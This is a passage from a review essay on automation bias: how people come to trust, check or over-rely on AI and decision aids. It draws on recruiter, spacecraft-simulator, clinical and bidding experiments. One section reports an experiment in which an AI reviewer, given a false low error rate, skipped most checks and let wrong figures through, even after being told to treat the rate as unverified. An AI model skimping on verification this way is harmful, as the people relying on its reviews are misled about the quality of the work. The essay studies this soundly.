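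He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. He told them the AI's accuracy in the instructions. Recruiters did the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI, learning after each whether their decision had been correct. They got no feedback on the last 32, which counted toward the results.

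The table's estimates cover those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The score, from 1 to 10, combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one.

| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
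| Score from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. The evidence for worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions between people using the good AI and those using the bad AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap in the confidence-weighted score is only borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for business readers, still calls the results "clear and striking".

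The evidence for the difference in time is much stronger. But recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and the number of sections they opened did not differ significantly either. The effect is better described as the bad AI making recruiters more attentive than as the good AI making them less attentive.

The rate at which recruiters followed the bad AI is also puzzling. Of every 100 recommendations, about 75 were right. To follow only 53 and still make about 75 correct decisions, recruiters would have had to follow roughly 52 right recommendations and one wrong one, rejecting nearly all of the AI's mistakes. That seems implausible for people who were right 72% of the time on their own. By the same arithmetic, recruiters followed about half of the good AI's mistakes. If both figures are sound, recruiters over-relied on the good AI far more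 than on the bad one, but the one for the bad AI is hard to believe.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had just copied the good AI. Using their own judgment, they were right about 74% of the time. Measured by correct decisions, these recruiters relied on the AI too little, or overruled it in the wrong cases. Collins adds that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have affected the recruiters.

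The recruiters had little chance to form an opinion from experience, since the good AI would have made about 1.2 mistakes in the eight practice applications and the bad AI about two. The stated accuracy, the wording and the practice record all favoured the good AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing fewer errors from the effect of reading that the AI was more accurate.

It does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection either. The recruiters with the good AI knew that it was more accurate, and it deserved less checking. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model supports the objection. In the model, a recruiter can follow the AI or make an effort to be certain of the right answer. If the effort offsets a tenth of the value of a right answer, the recruiter makes it only when following the AI carries more than a 10% risk of being wrong. With a better AI, the risk is below 10% more often,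 so the recruiter accepts small risks more often, and total accuracy can fall.

The recruiter in the model gains from a better AI even when accuracy drops, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the extra mistakes. Their reliance on the AI is therefore a reasoned choice, not carelessness. An employer who cares only about accuracy would be worse off, and would need to change the recruiter's incentives or make checking easier. The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, but recruiters working unaided were right only 72% of the time.

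### Changing only the believed error rate

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends the checking rule to cover how long to check as well as whether to check. In its model, spending more time on a draft makes finding an error more likely, but each extra minute helps less. Someone who knows the true error rate checks until another minute is no longer worth spending, while someone who underestimates the rate stops sooner and misses more errors.

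Underestimating how often errors occur does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average when there is one. If errors are common enough to be worth looking for even at the lower believed rate, someone who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the later effects of missed errors, while someone who thinks they are ten times more common loses about seven. A clerk who has to guess the error rate from a short record therefore has a reason to guess high.

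Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and not on people. The reviewer received short financial briefs and could check them by looking up lines in the companies' accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, and 30% did.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it made lookups on all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. By the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the harm came entirely from the lookups it didn't make.

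This design answers Moray and Inagaki's objection because Lijo changed only what the reviewer believed, keeping the briefs, the true error rate and the stakes the same in both conditions. The reviewer's behaviour was also sensible given the false number, since a full check would not have been worthwhile if the error rate had really been 3%.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to people. The reviewer had exact prices in its instructions and no other work waiting, whereas a clerk usually has to guess what a missed error costs. Lijo also stated the error rate, while a clerk has to infer it from cases, and people tend to give rare events even less weight when they learn about them that way.

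Warning the reviewer to doubt the 3% figure made almost no difference. In another 40 reviews, Lijo gave the same figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about past performance as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing.

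## Showing people failures, or only warning them

Lijo's reviewer was an AI model, and people might take a warning more seriously. In a series of experiments, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology warned every participant that a diagnostic aid could fail, but let only some of them see it fail. Later, the aid failed for everyone. The groups differed mainly in their example cases, so these experiments are the most direct test of whether people who have seen no errors check less.

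### The Berlin simulator

Participants looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. The system normally ran by itself, but occasionally a valve stuck or leaked, or a sensor failed. The participant then had to work out what had broken, order the right repair and keep the cabin stable for the 60 seconds the repair took. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking competed with other work, as it did in the flight simulators where people became complacent.

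The aid sounds an alarm when something breaks, names the fault and proposes a repair. Users can therefore make an omission error by missing a fault when the alarm fails to sound, or a commission error by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

The readings that would expose either failure are hidden. Participants have to click on a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of recent values to see it, and it disappears after ten seconds. The computer records every click, and the researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could calculate how much of the necessary checking each person did. This provides the kind of standard Moray and Inagaki had asked for, although it assumes that a full check is always worth the effort.

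The participants were mostly engineering students who had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before using the aid. When they followed a wrong diagnosis, they had the skill and information to find the error.

### Two missed faults in training

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes an earlier experiment, published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008. All 24 participants knew that the decision aid could fail, but those who also received wrong diagnoses from it during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced the risk of over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants followed it, which would be five people.

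Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied the other kind of failure, in which the aid gives no alarm when a fault occurs. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. They told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, the students dealt with ten faults. The aid detected all ten for one group but missed two for the other, so the second group saw a 20% error rate. Participants wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done, so nobody could overlook the misses.

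The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

The students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely while it seemed to be running well. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened an average of 19.1 readings per minute, compared with 14.4 for the students who had only been warned. At the aid's first miss, 80% of the students who had only been warned made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults before.

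These percentages come from very few people. They are consistent with eight errors among ten people in the warned-only group and two among eleven in the other group. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.009 in a two-sided exact test), but its true size is uncertain. On those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 44% to 97% in the warned-only group and from 2% to 52% in the other.

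By the aid's second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, with omission errors at 22% in the warned-only group and 18% in the other. The warned-only group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. But most of them missed a fault before they learned it, which could have been serious on a real spacecraft. Worsening conditions in the cabin also helped them notice the fault, whereas a clerk may get no such sign of a duplicate payment.

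Everyone heard the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. People with no warning might have done even worse. But the warning alone clearly did not prepare most of this group for the first silent alarm.

### A lesson about one kind of failure

Seeing missed faults did not help people reject the wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 23 participants, 74% followed it, with little difference between the two groups.

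Checking the aid's diagnoses would have helped. During the first nine faults, the people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnoses, while those who later followed it had opened 49%. But the group that had seen the aid miss faults in training checked no more than the group that had only been warned, and both opened about 60% of the needed readings on average.

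The comparison at the last fault is less clear-cut than it looks, because by then the warned-only group had also been through two misses. But this makes the result more striking, because three-quarters of all participants accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis even though it had recently failed to alert them to two faults.

Bahner and colleagues cite a 2006 conference paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that reported the reverse pattern, though it may describe the same experiment as their 2008 paper. People who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not look at the readings more often while the alarm was silent. In both cases, people became more careful only about the job they had seen the aid do badly.

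Bahner and colleagues see this as partly useful, since people who can tell a weak function from a strong one can put their effort where it is needed instead of distrusting every diagnosis because of a faulty alarm. But it also means that training with one kind of failure can leave people vulnerable to another, and the researchers recommend that training cover every function of an aid and each way it can fail.

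This conclusion is uncertain. Experiments with about a dozen people per group could easily miss a modest benefit, and the evidence comes from comparing experiments that each used one kind of failure. A better test would randomly assign people to see alarms that fail to sound, wrong diagnoses, both or neither. Older evidence also points the other way, as Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

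If the same pattern holds for clerks, one who sees the model approve a duplicate receipt in training will look out for duplicates but perhaps not for altered amounts. This extrapolates from the Berlin results, which concern two separate jobs, not two kinds of mistake within one job. The recommendation to cover every failure would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, since nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong.

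### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

A larger experiment varied both whether people had seen the aid fail and how long it had worked well. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. All the students first practised with an aid that made no mistakes, and heard that it was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. In two of the groups, the aid got the first fault of the session wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one, which was the test.

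| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues has the same results, including the number of men and women and every count in this table. It is the same experiment published again in a journal, so it is not a replication.

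Seeing one failure reduced the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. The researchers reported p < 0.03, but an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.049. If one of the nine people who followed the wrong diagnosis without having seen a failure had caught the error, the exact test would have given about 0.09. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing alongside the earlier experiments, whose results were in the same direction.

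The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference to whether people followed the wrong one. Among those who had seen no failure, half as many followed it after 20 correct diagnoses as after five. The researchers had expected people to be easier to fool after 20, because they thought each correct diagnosis would raise trust a little, people with more trust would check less, and the absence of bad consequences would encourage them to check less still.

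As expected, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks in the group with the long clean record. But this did not lead to over-reliance. These students opened about 92% of the necessary readings throughout, with no significant decline.

This is evidence against a simple build-up of trust as the explanation, but doesn't rule it out. With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 37 percentage points to a rise of about ten when the record lengthens from five diagnoses to 20. The students in the longer session also had an extra hour and a half of practice, which may have made wrong diagnoses easier to spot. Trust may have mostly built up before the count began, since everyone had already practised with a faultless aid. Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge that 20 diagnoses in two hours are a poor substitute for the months or years people take to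 get used to a system at work.

The early failure changed the students' behaviour for longer than it changed their opinions. Their trust dropped sharply, then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, so a manager who surveyed them at the end might have thought the lesson was wearing off. But two hours after the failure, they still opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the group that had seen no failure, and they did not take significantly longer to decide.

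Catching more wrong diagnoses would do little good if people also began to reject correct ones. Reichenbach and colleagues did not measure whether they did, but the danger is smaller here than in many AI tasks, because someone who doubts a correct diagnosis can confirm it by reading the right gauges.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, only six had skipped a necessary reading. The other five had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

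The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not give the right answer. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but had followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Only four of the 77 people who had caught the error failed to recall everything they had checked. Those who missed it may partly have adjusted their memories to fit the choice they had just made, but their answers suggest that people can check readings without taking in what they show.

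The first experiment in the 2012 paper, which used different students, supports this. In it, 42 people were warned that the aid was not perfectly reliable and explicitly told to check its diagnoses, then worked with one of three versions of it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses during the session and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 people followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of 14 people working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who followed it had opened every reading needed to check it.

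The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer per reading than they had when the aid was right. Both groups would have looked diligent in a log of clicks. Likewise, an office that counts how many files a clerk opens could overestimate how much the clerk is checking.

Some of the reduction in checking was sensible. Over the session, people stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while continuing to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. They skipped the largest share of necessary steps when checking took the most work. They completed 97.6% of these steps for the simplest faults, but 91.1% for the most complex ones, which required them to adjust the system and watch what happened.

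The aid also helped people make more correct diagnoses overall, even counting the fault it got wrong. People who used it diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with 91% for people without it. Whether that makes up for the errors it caused depends on how bad a wrong repair would be.

### Why seeing a failure might teach more

In the gambling experiments, people gave rare events more weight when they read the odds than when they learned them from experience. The Berlin results seem to show the opposite, since people who experienced failures were more careful than people who were only told about them.

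The two findings are compatible because the Berlin warnings didn't say how often the aid would fail. An aid that is "not perfect" might fail on one fault in five or one in 5,000, and by the checking rule in the previous section, those rates call for very different amounts of checking. The students who were only warned then watched the aid succeed every time, and that was their only evidence about the rate. The students who saw the alarm miss two of ten faults learned that it failed often and that it could fail by staying silent.

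In the silent-alarm experiment, those students also practiced noticing faults without an alarm, and the experimenter told them how well they had done. Either the practice or the feedback might have made them more watchful even if they had drawn no conclusion about the error rate. They may also have guessed that an experimenter who had arranged two silent alarms in training would arrange more in the test.

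The Berlin experiments compare a vague warning with a vivid and informative demonstration, so they do not show that experiencing failures works better than a precise warning. To test that, researchers would have to tell one group that the alarm misses about two faults in ten, let another group see it miss faults at that rate, and give both groups the same practice.

### Warnings about an AI model's errors

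In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people how often an AI would be wrong. Participants pretended to be clinicians looking for an invented disease and had to decide whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, all with a close split of 60% to 40%. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

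The first experiment compared three groups of students, 175 in total. One group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people made mistakes on the kind of picture the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two subgroups of equal size.

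| Experiment | What people read about errors | Mistakes with the AI | Mistakes afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

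In the first experiment, people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong recommendations more often as the task went on, while those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed them at a steady rate. The difference between the groups was significant in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The direct comparison between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant, so the data do not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy.

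The general warning reduced mistakes in the second experiment, but the same words made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Individuals varied enough that both results are compatible with a single modest effect. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about nine percentage points.

Vicente and Matute also argue that in the third experiment the warning protected people after the AI was switched off. They note that unwarned people differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while warned people did not. But testing whether the warning helped requires comparing warned people with unwarned people, and those two groups did not differ significantly. The fall from 24% to 15% could be real, but this experiment does not establish that.

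In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and on average these people estimated its error rate at about 20%, slightly above the true 16.7%. They could also have done the task alone, as the 4% in the last row shows. Yet they accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations, so ignorance of the AI's errors was not the main problem. The students who overestimated the chance of a big loss and gambled anyway had shown a similar mismatch between belief and behavior.

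### Telling people to stay sceptical

A firmer instruction did no better in an experiment where the advice became much worse partway through. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out for themselves, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

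All participants read that the AI was good but could make errors. Half also read that they should remain cautious, that some errors would be obvious to a human, and that their intuition was a useful guide. The experiment therefore compared a mild warning with a strong one.

The researchers scored performance with d′, which measures how well someone tells two categories apart and is zero for guessing. Advice raised d′ above what people achieved alone by 0.89 in the group with the mild warning and 0.85 in the sceptical group. Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Correct advice helped the sceptical group slightly less, by 1.4 compared with 1.5, and this difference was more reliable. If the instruction had any effect, it made people reject some good advice. The researchers ran each of the two tasks in a laboratory and online, and only one of these four versions showed a benefit.

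The long run of errors did not teach people much either. After roughly 29 pieces of wrong advice in the bad phase, they performed no better than before it. Their trust fell and their distrust rose (the paper's abstract reverses this), but only once accuracy had dropped below 75%. When the advice improved, their performance returned to its earlier level but their trust did not. The Berlin students, by contrast, had regained trust while they kept checking.

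The most likely reason for the difference is whether people could check their suspicions. A Berlin student who doubted a diagnosis could check it by opening three or four readings, while someone who doubts that a face is real can only look at the same picture again and rely on the same uncertain judgment. Peters and Scharlau did not test whether participants could recognize a wrong recommendation. If participants couldn't, more scepticism would probably do about as much harm as good, or more, since most of the advice was correct.

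That also helps explain why warning people worked better in Vicente and Matute's study. Their participants could see the answer in the picture with a little care, so the warning only had to make them look. Even then, it did not work reliably. A warning seems to have a chance of working when checking is quick and people can recognize an error, and much less of a chance when either condition is missing. The Berlin students could recognize errors, but checking took effort and they had other tasks to do, and a general warning was not enough.

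When a warning appears may also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite two studies of chatbot disclaimers. Metzger and colleagues showed a disclaimer before the conversation and found no effect on attitudes towards the answers. Bo and colleagues kept one on the screen throughout, and over-reliance fell. Two studies are weak evidence, especially as they measured different things, though a reminder beside each answer does reach people when they are deciding whether to check it. But people may learn to ignore a message that is always there.

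### Training doctors to use AI critically

A longer course might work where a one-sentence warning on a screen does not. All 44 participants in the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

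The physicians, who worked in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's short summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

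Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably larger. If they accounted for the whole 14-point gap, the loss would be about 28 points per flawed case.

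Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial provides little evidence about whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. No group worked without AI either, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. A physician who ignored all the recommendations might also have scored below 84.9%.

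The course taught the physicians about AI models in general. It is unclear whether they had also practised on cases where this model gave a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and then found out the right answer. Such practice would have been closer to the Berlin students' experience. A trial could compare the two approaches by giving one group the general course and another the same number of hours of practice with planted errors, then showing both groups the same flawed recommendations.

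Any such training would have to teach people to tell when an AI has misled them, which may not come naturally. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a study of 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical rotations, AI improved diagnostic accuracy overall, mainly among those who had done poorly without it. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but their ratings didn't show whether the change was for the better. However, they were rating the AI's influence, and asking whether it had helped might have separated the two groups.

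## Varying the number of errors in a demonstration

The Berlin experiments mostly compared people who had seen an aid fail with people who had not. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) instead varied how many failures people saw and then measured how much they would pay to use the tool.

### Ten diagrams and a bid

The 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams made of linked boxes. For each one they saw a sketch and a written prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. Depending on the group, the tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. A summary screen then showed everyone the share of failures.

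Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with each success paying $0.50. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a standard procedure from economics in which the computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays that price and uses the tool. Otherwise, the participant pays nothing and does not use it.

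The bid decides whether people buy but not what they pay, so their best bid is what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 70% chance of success should bid 0.7 × $0.50, or $0.35. If they bid $0.45, they might pay $0.40 for something worth $0.35 to them, and if they bid $0.25, they might miss buying it for $0.30.

The break-even bids below assume that the tool would succeed as often for participants as it had in the demonstration.

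| Errors in ten diagrams | Break-even bid | Mean bid | Success rate that would justify the mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid slightly less after seeing more errors. Between one error and five, the value of the chance they were bidding on fell by 20 cents, while the mean bid fell by six cents. The drops in bids from one error to three (p = 0.009) and from three to five (p = 0.028) were both significant in the one-sided tests the researchers had planned, though the second would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

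The mean bids also stayed below break-even in every group, and they were furthest below it among the people who had seen the fewest errors. By this measure, people did not over-rely on the tool even after seeing only one error in ten, and if anything they relied on it too little.

### Why the bids were so low

Participants were not necessarily wrong to respond weakly to ten cases, because they already had opinions about AI. The three mean bids match what someone would offer if they combined the demonstration with 23 earlier attempts, nine of them successful. Whether it was reasonable to start out that pessimistic depends on how well the tool worked for participants.

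Participants had to write their own prompts, whereas the demonstration had used prompts supposedly written by somebody else. A person could think highly of the tool but doubt their own ability to instruct it. If fewer than 54% of participants' prompts would have worked, a bid of $0.27 was too high, and the people who had seen one error were over-relying on the tool after all.

Dislike of risk could also lower the bids, but it does not easily explain their pattern. Bids came closest to break-even after five errors, where cautious people should have fallen furthest short, because the outcome is least certain when the tool succeeds half of the time. Bidding badly also cost people little. If every price from zero to $0.50 was equally likely, someone who bid $0.27 for a chance worth $0.45 gave up only about three cents per diagram.

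The summary screen showed people how often the tool had failed, so they didn't have to remember. A clerk who keeps no tally might respond to the number of errors even less. The bids also measure willingness to use a tool, not willingness to check its work. A clerk whose office has already installed the model decides only whether to check its work.

Every participant saw at least one error, which is the biggest gap in this evidence about rarely seen errors. Extending the trend suggests that people would bid about 28 or 29 cents after a flawless demonstration, far below the $0.50 it would seem to justify. But a perfect record might affect people differently from a nearly perfect one.

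### Four right answers out of four

A later experiment includes the missing group, though it is not a replication. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the advisor was right in all, two or none of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the student.

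For some students, this meant that the advisor was arguing against a correct answer. After a clean record, 96% of them (23 of 24) gave up that answer for the false one, compared with 71% (15 of 21) after a mixed record. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and the difference is in the expected direction, but the groups were small and an exact test gives p of about 0.04. The researchers' planned comparison also included students whose first answer had been wrong. There the figures were 95% and 80%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

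The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, so many students were giving up little more than a guess. This may partly explain why over-reliance was so common here but absent from the mean bids. The advice was also free and came with arguments, while people in the diagram experiment had to pay in advance for an output they could not see.

The students trusted the advisor before it had any record. The advisor that was always right persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation, and 95% by the fourth. For the advisor with the mixed record, the figure fell from 77% to 54%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust generally started high and fell when people saw errors. If they are right, a clean record is harmful mainly because it leaves people's initial trust intact.

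Errors lowered trust only if people found out about them. With feedback, people adopted the answers of a consistently right advisor 67% of the time and those of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the right advisor and 48% for the wrong one. A clerk who never opens the files gets no feedback either.

### What people hear and what they see

People often hear how accurate a model is before they see it work. The speed-dating experiment described earlier, in which a better record raised reliance, was the last of three by Yin and colleagues. In the first, they told 1,994 people that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, or gave them no figure, and then showed everyone the same predictions. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After people learned that the model had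 got 80% of the first 20 cases right, the stated accuracy accounted for 1.4%.

The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated figure still made a significant difference after the model got all 20 cases right, but not after it got only 55% right. A model that is 60% accurate would get 20 in a row right about four times in 100,000, so people should have discarded the lower figure unless those cases were unusually easy, but they evidently still gave it some weight. In the third experiment, a wider gap in stated accuracy, between 50% and 90%, still mattered after the model got 55% right, so a poor record does not always cancel the effect of a high stated accuracy.

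People also seem to compare the model with themselves. In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, even among people who had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model on the first 20 cases. Similarly, a clerk who often misses duplicates might come to trust a mediocre model, and would be right to if the model misses fewer than the clerk does.

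Telling people a model's accuracy can raise their trust in it even when that accuracy is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to detect deception trusted a model's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the figure in terms of frequencies removed almost all of this effect.

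Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran a similar test with language models. Each of 162 people read a page that described one of six models accurately or presented it as a better or worse model than it was, then used that model for three tasks. People who read the flattering description started with a higher opinion of the model. This difference shrank with use but did not disappear, and the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinions changed.

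The description had no significant effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model people actually used. But the description may have affected how much they relied on the model. When the task was to invent funny phrases from sets of initials, people given the flattering description submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's wording as those from people given the unflattering one.

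Knowing how accurate an AI is doesn't seem to change the basic way people respond to its advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and then revised their estimates. Whether or not they knew the AI's accuracy, they changed their estimates most when it contradicted a judgment they had been nearly sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

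### From one answer to other tasks

In the diagram experiment, people saw the tool do the same kind of task they would later use it for. Users of a general-purpose model also have to guess how well it will do on tasks they have never seen it attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again.

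For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it, and collected 18,972 responses. A program trained on those responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. These figures don't measure the size of the revisions, but they suggest that people draw conclusions about other tasks more often from a model's failures than from its successes.

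Some of those conclusions were wrong. People who saw Llama-2, an older language model, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

Vafa and colleagues argue that more capable models can mislead people more than less capable ones when mistakes have serious consequences. They used their program to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 had the best match when people needed only 50% confidence before using a model, but the worst when they needed 99%. However, the eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, on a scale from zero to one, and each came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The reversal may be due to chance, and all eight models are now long out of date.

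Two other papers support the idea behind it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a person, and assume that what is hard for people is hard for the AI. They gave 414 school mathematics questions to an early version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and hard. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest.

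This assumption can lead people to use an AI for the wrong tasks even after they have seen it make many errors. In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics task to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The tasks came in two colours. The AI got 66% of the tasks in each colour right, while humans got 78% right in one colour and 23% in the other, so it was best to use humans for the first colour and the AI for the second.

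When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Similarly, a clerk who sees the model read handwriting that nobody in the office can read might trust it to add up the totals.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

If people judge an AI the way they judge a person, a mistake on an easy task should count against it more than one on a hard task. Dreyfuss and Raux found this when they showed people a single failure by ChatGPT. Their estimates imply that failing one of the easiest questions lowered people's confidence by about five percentage points more than failing one of the hardest. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites similar evidence from 2006 that people underestimate a detection system if it fails on images that look easy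 to them.

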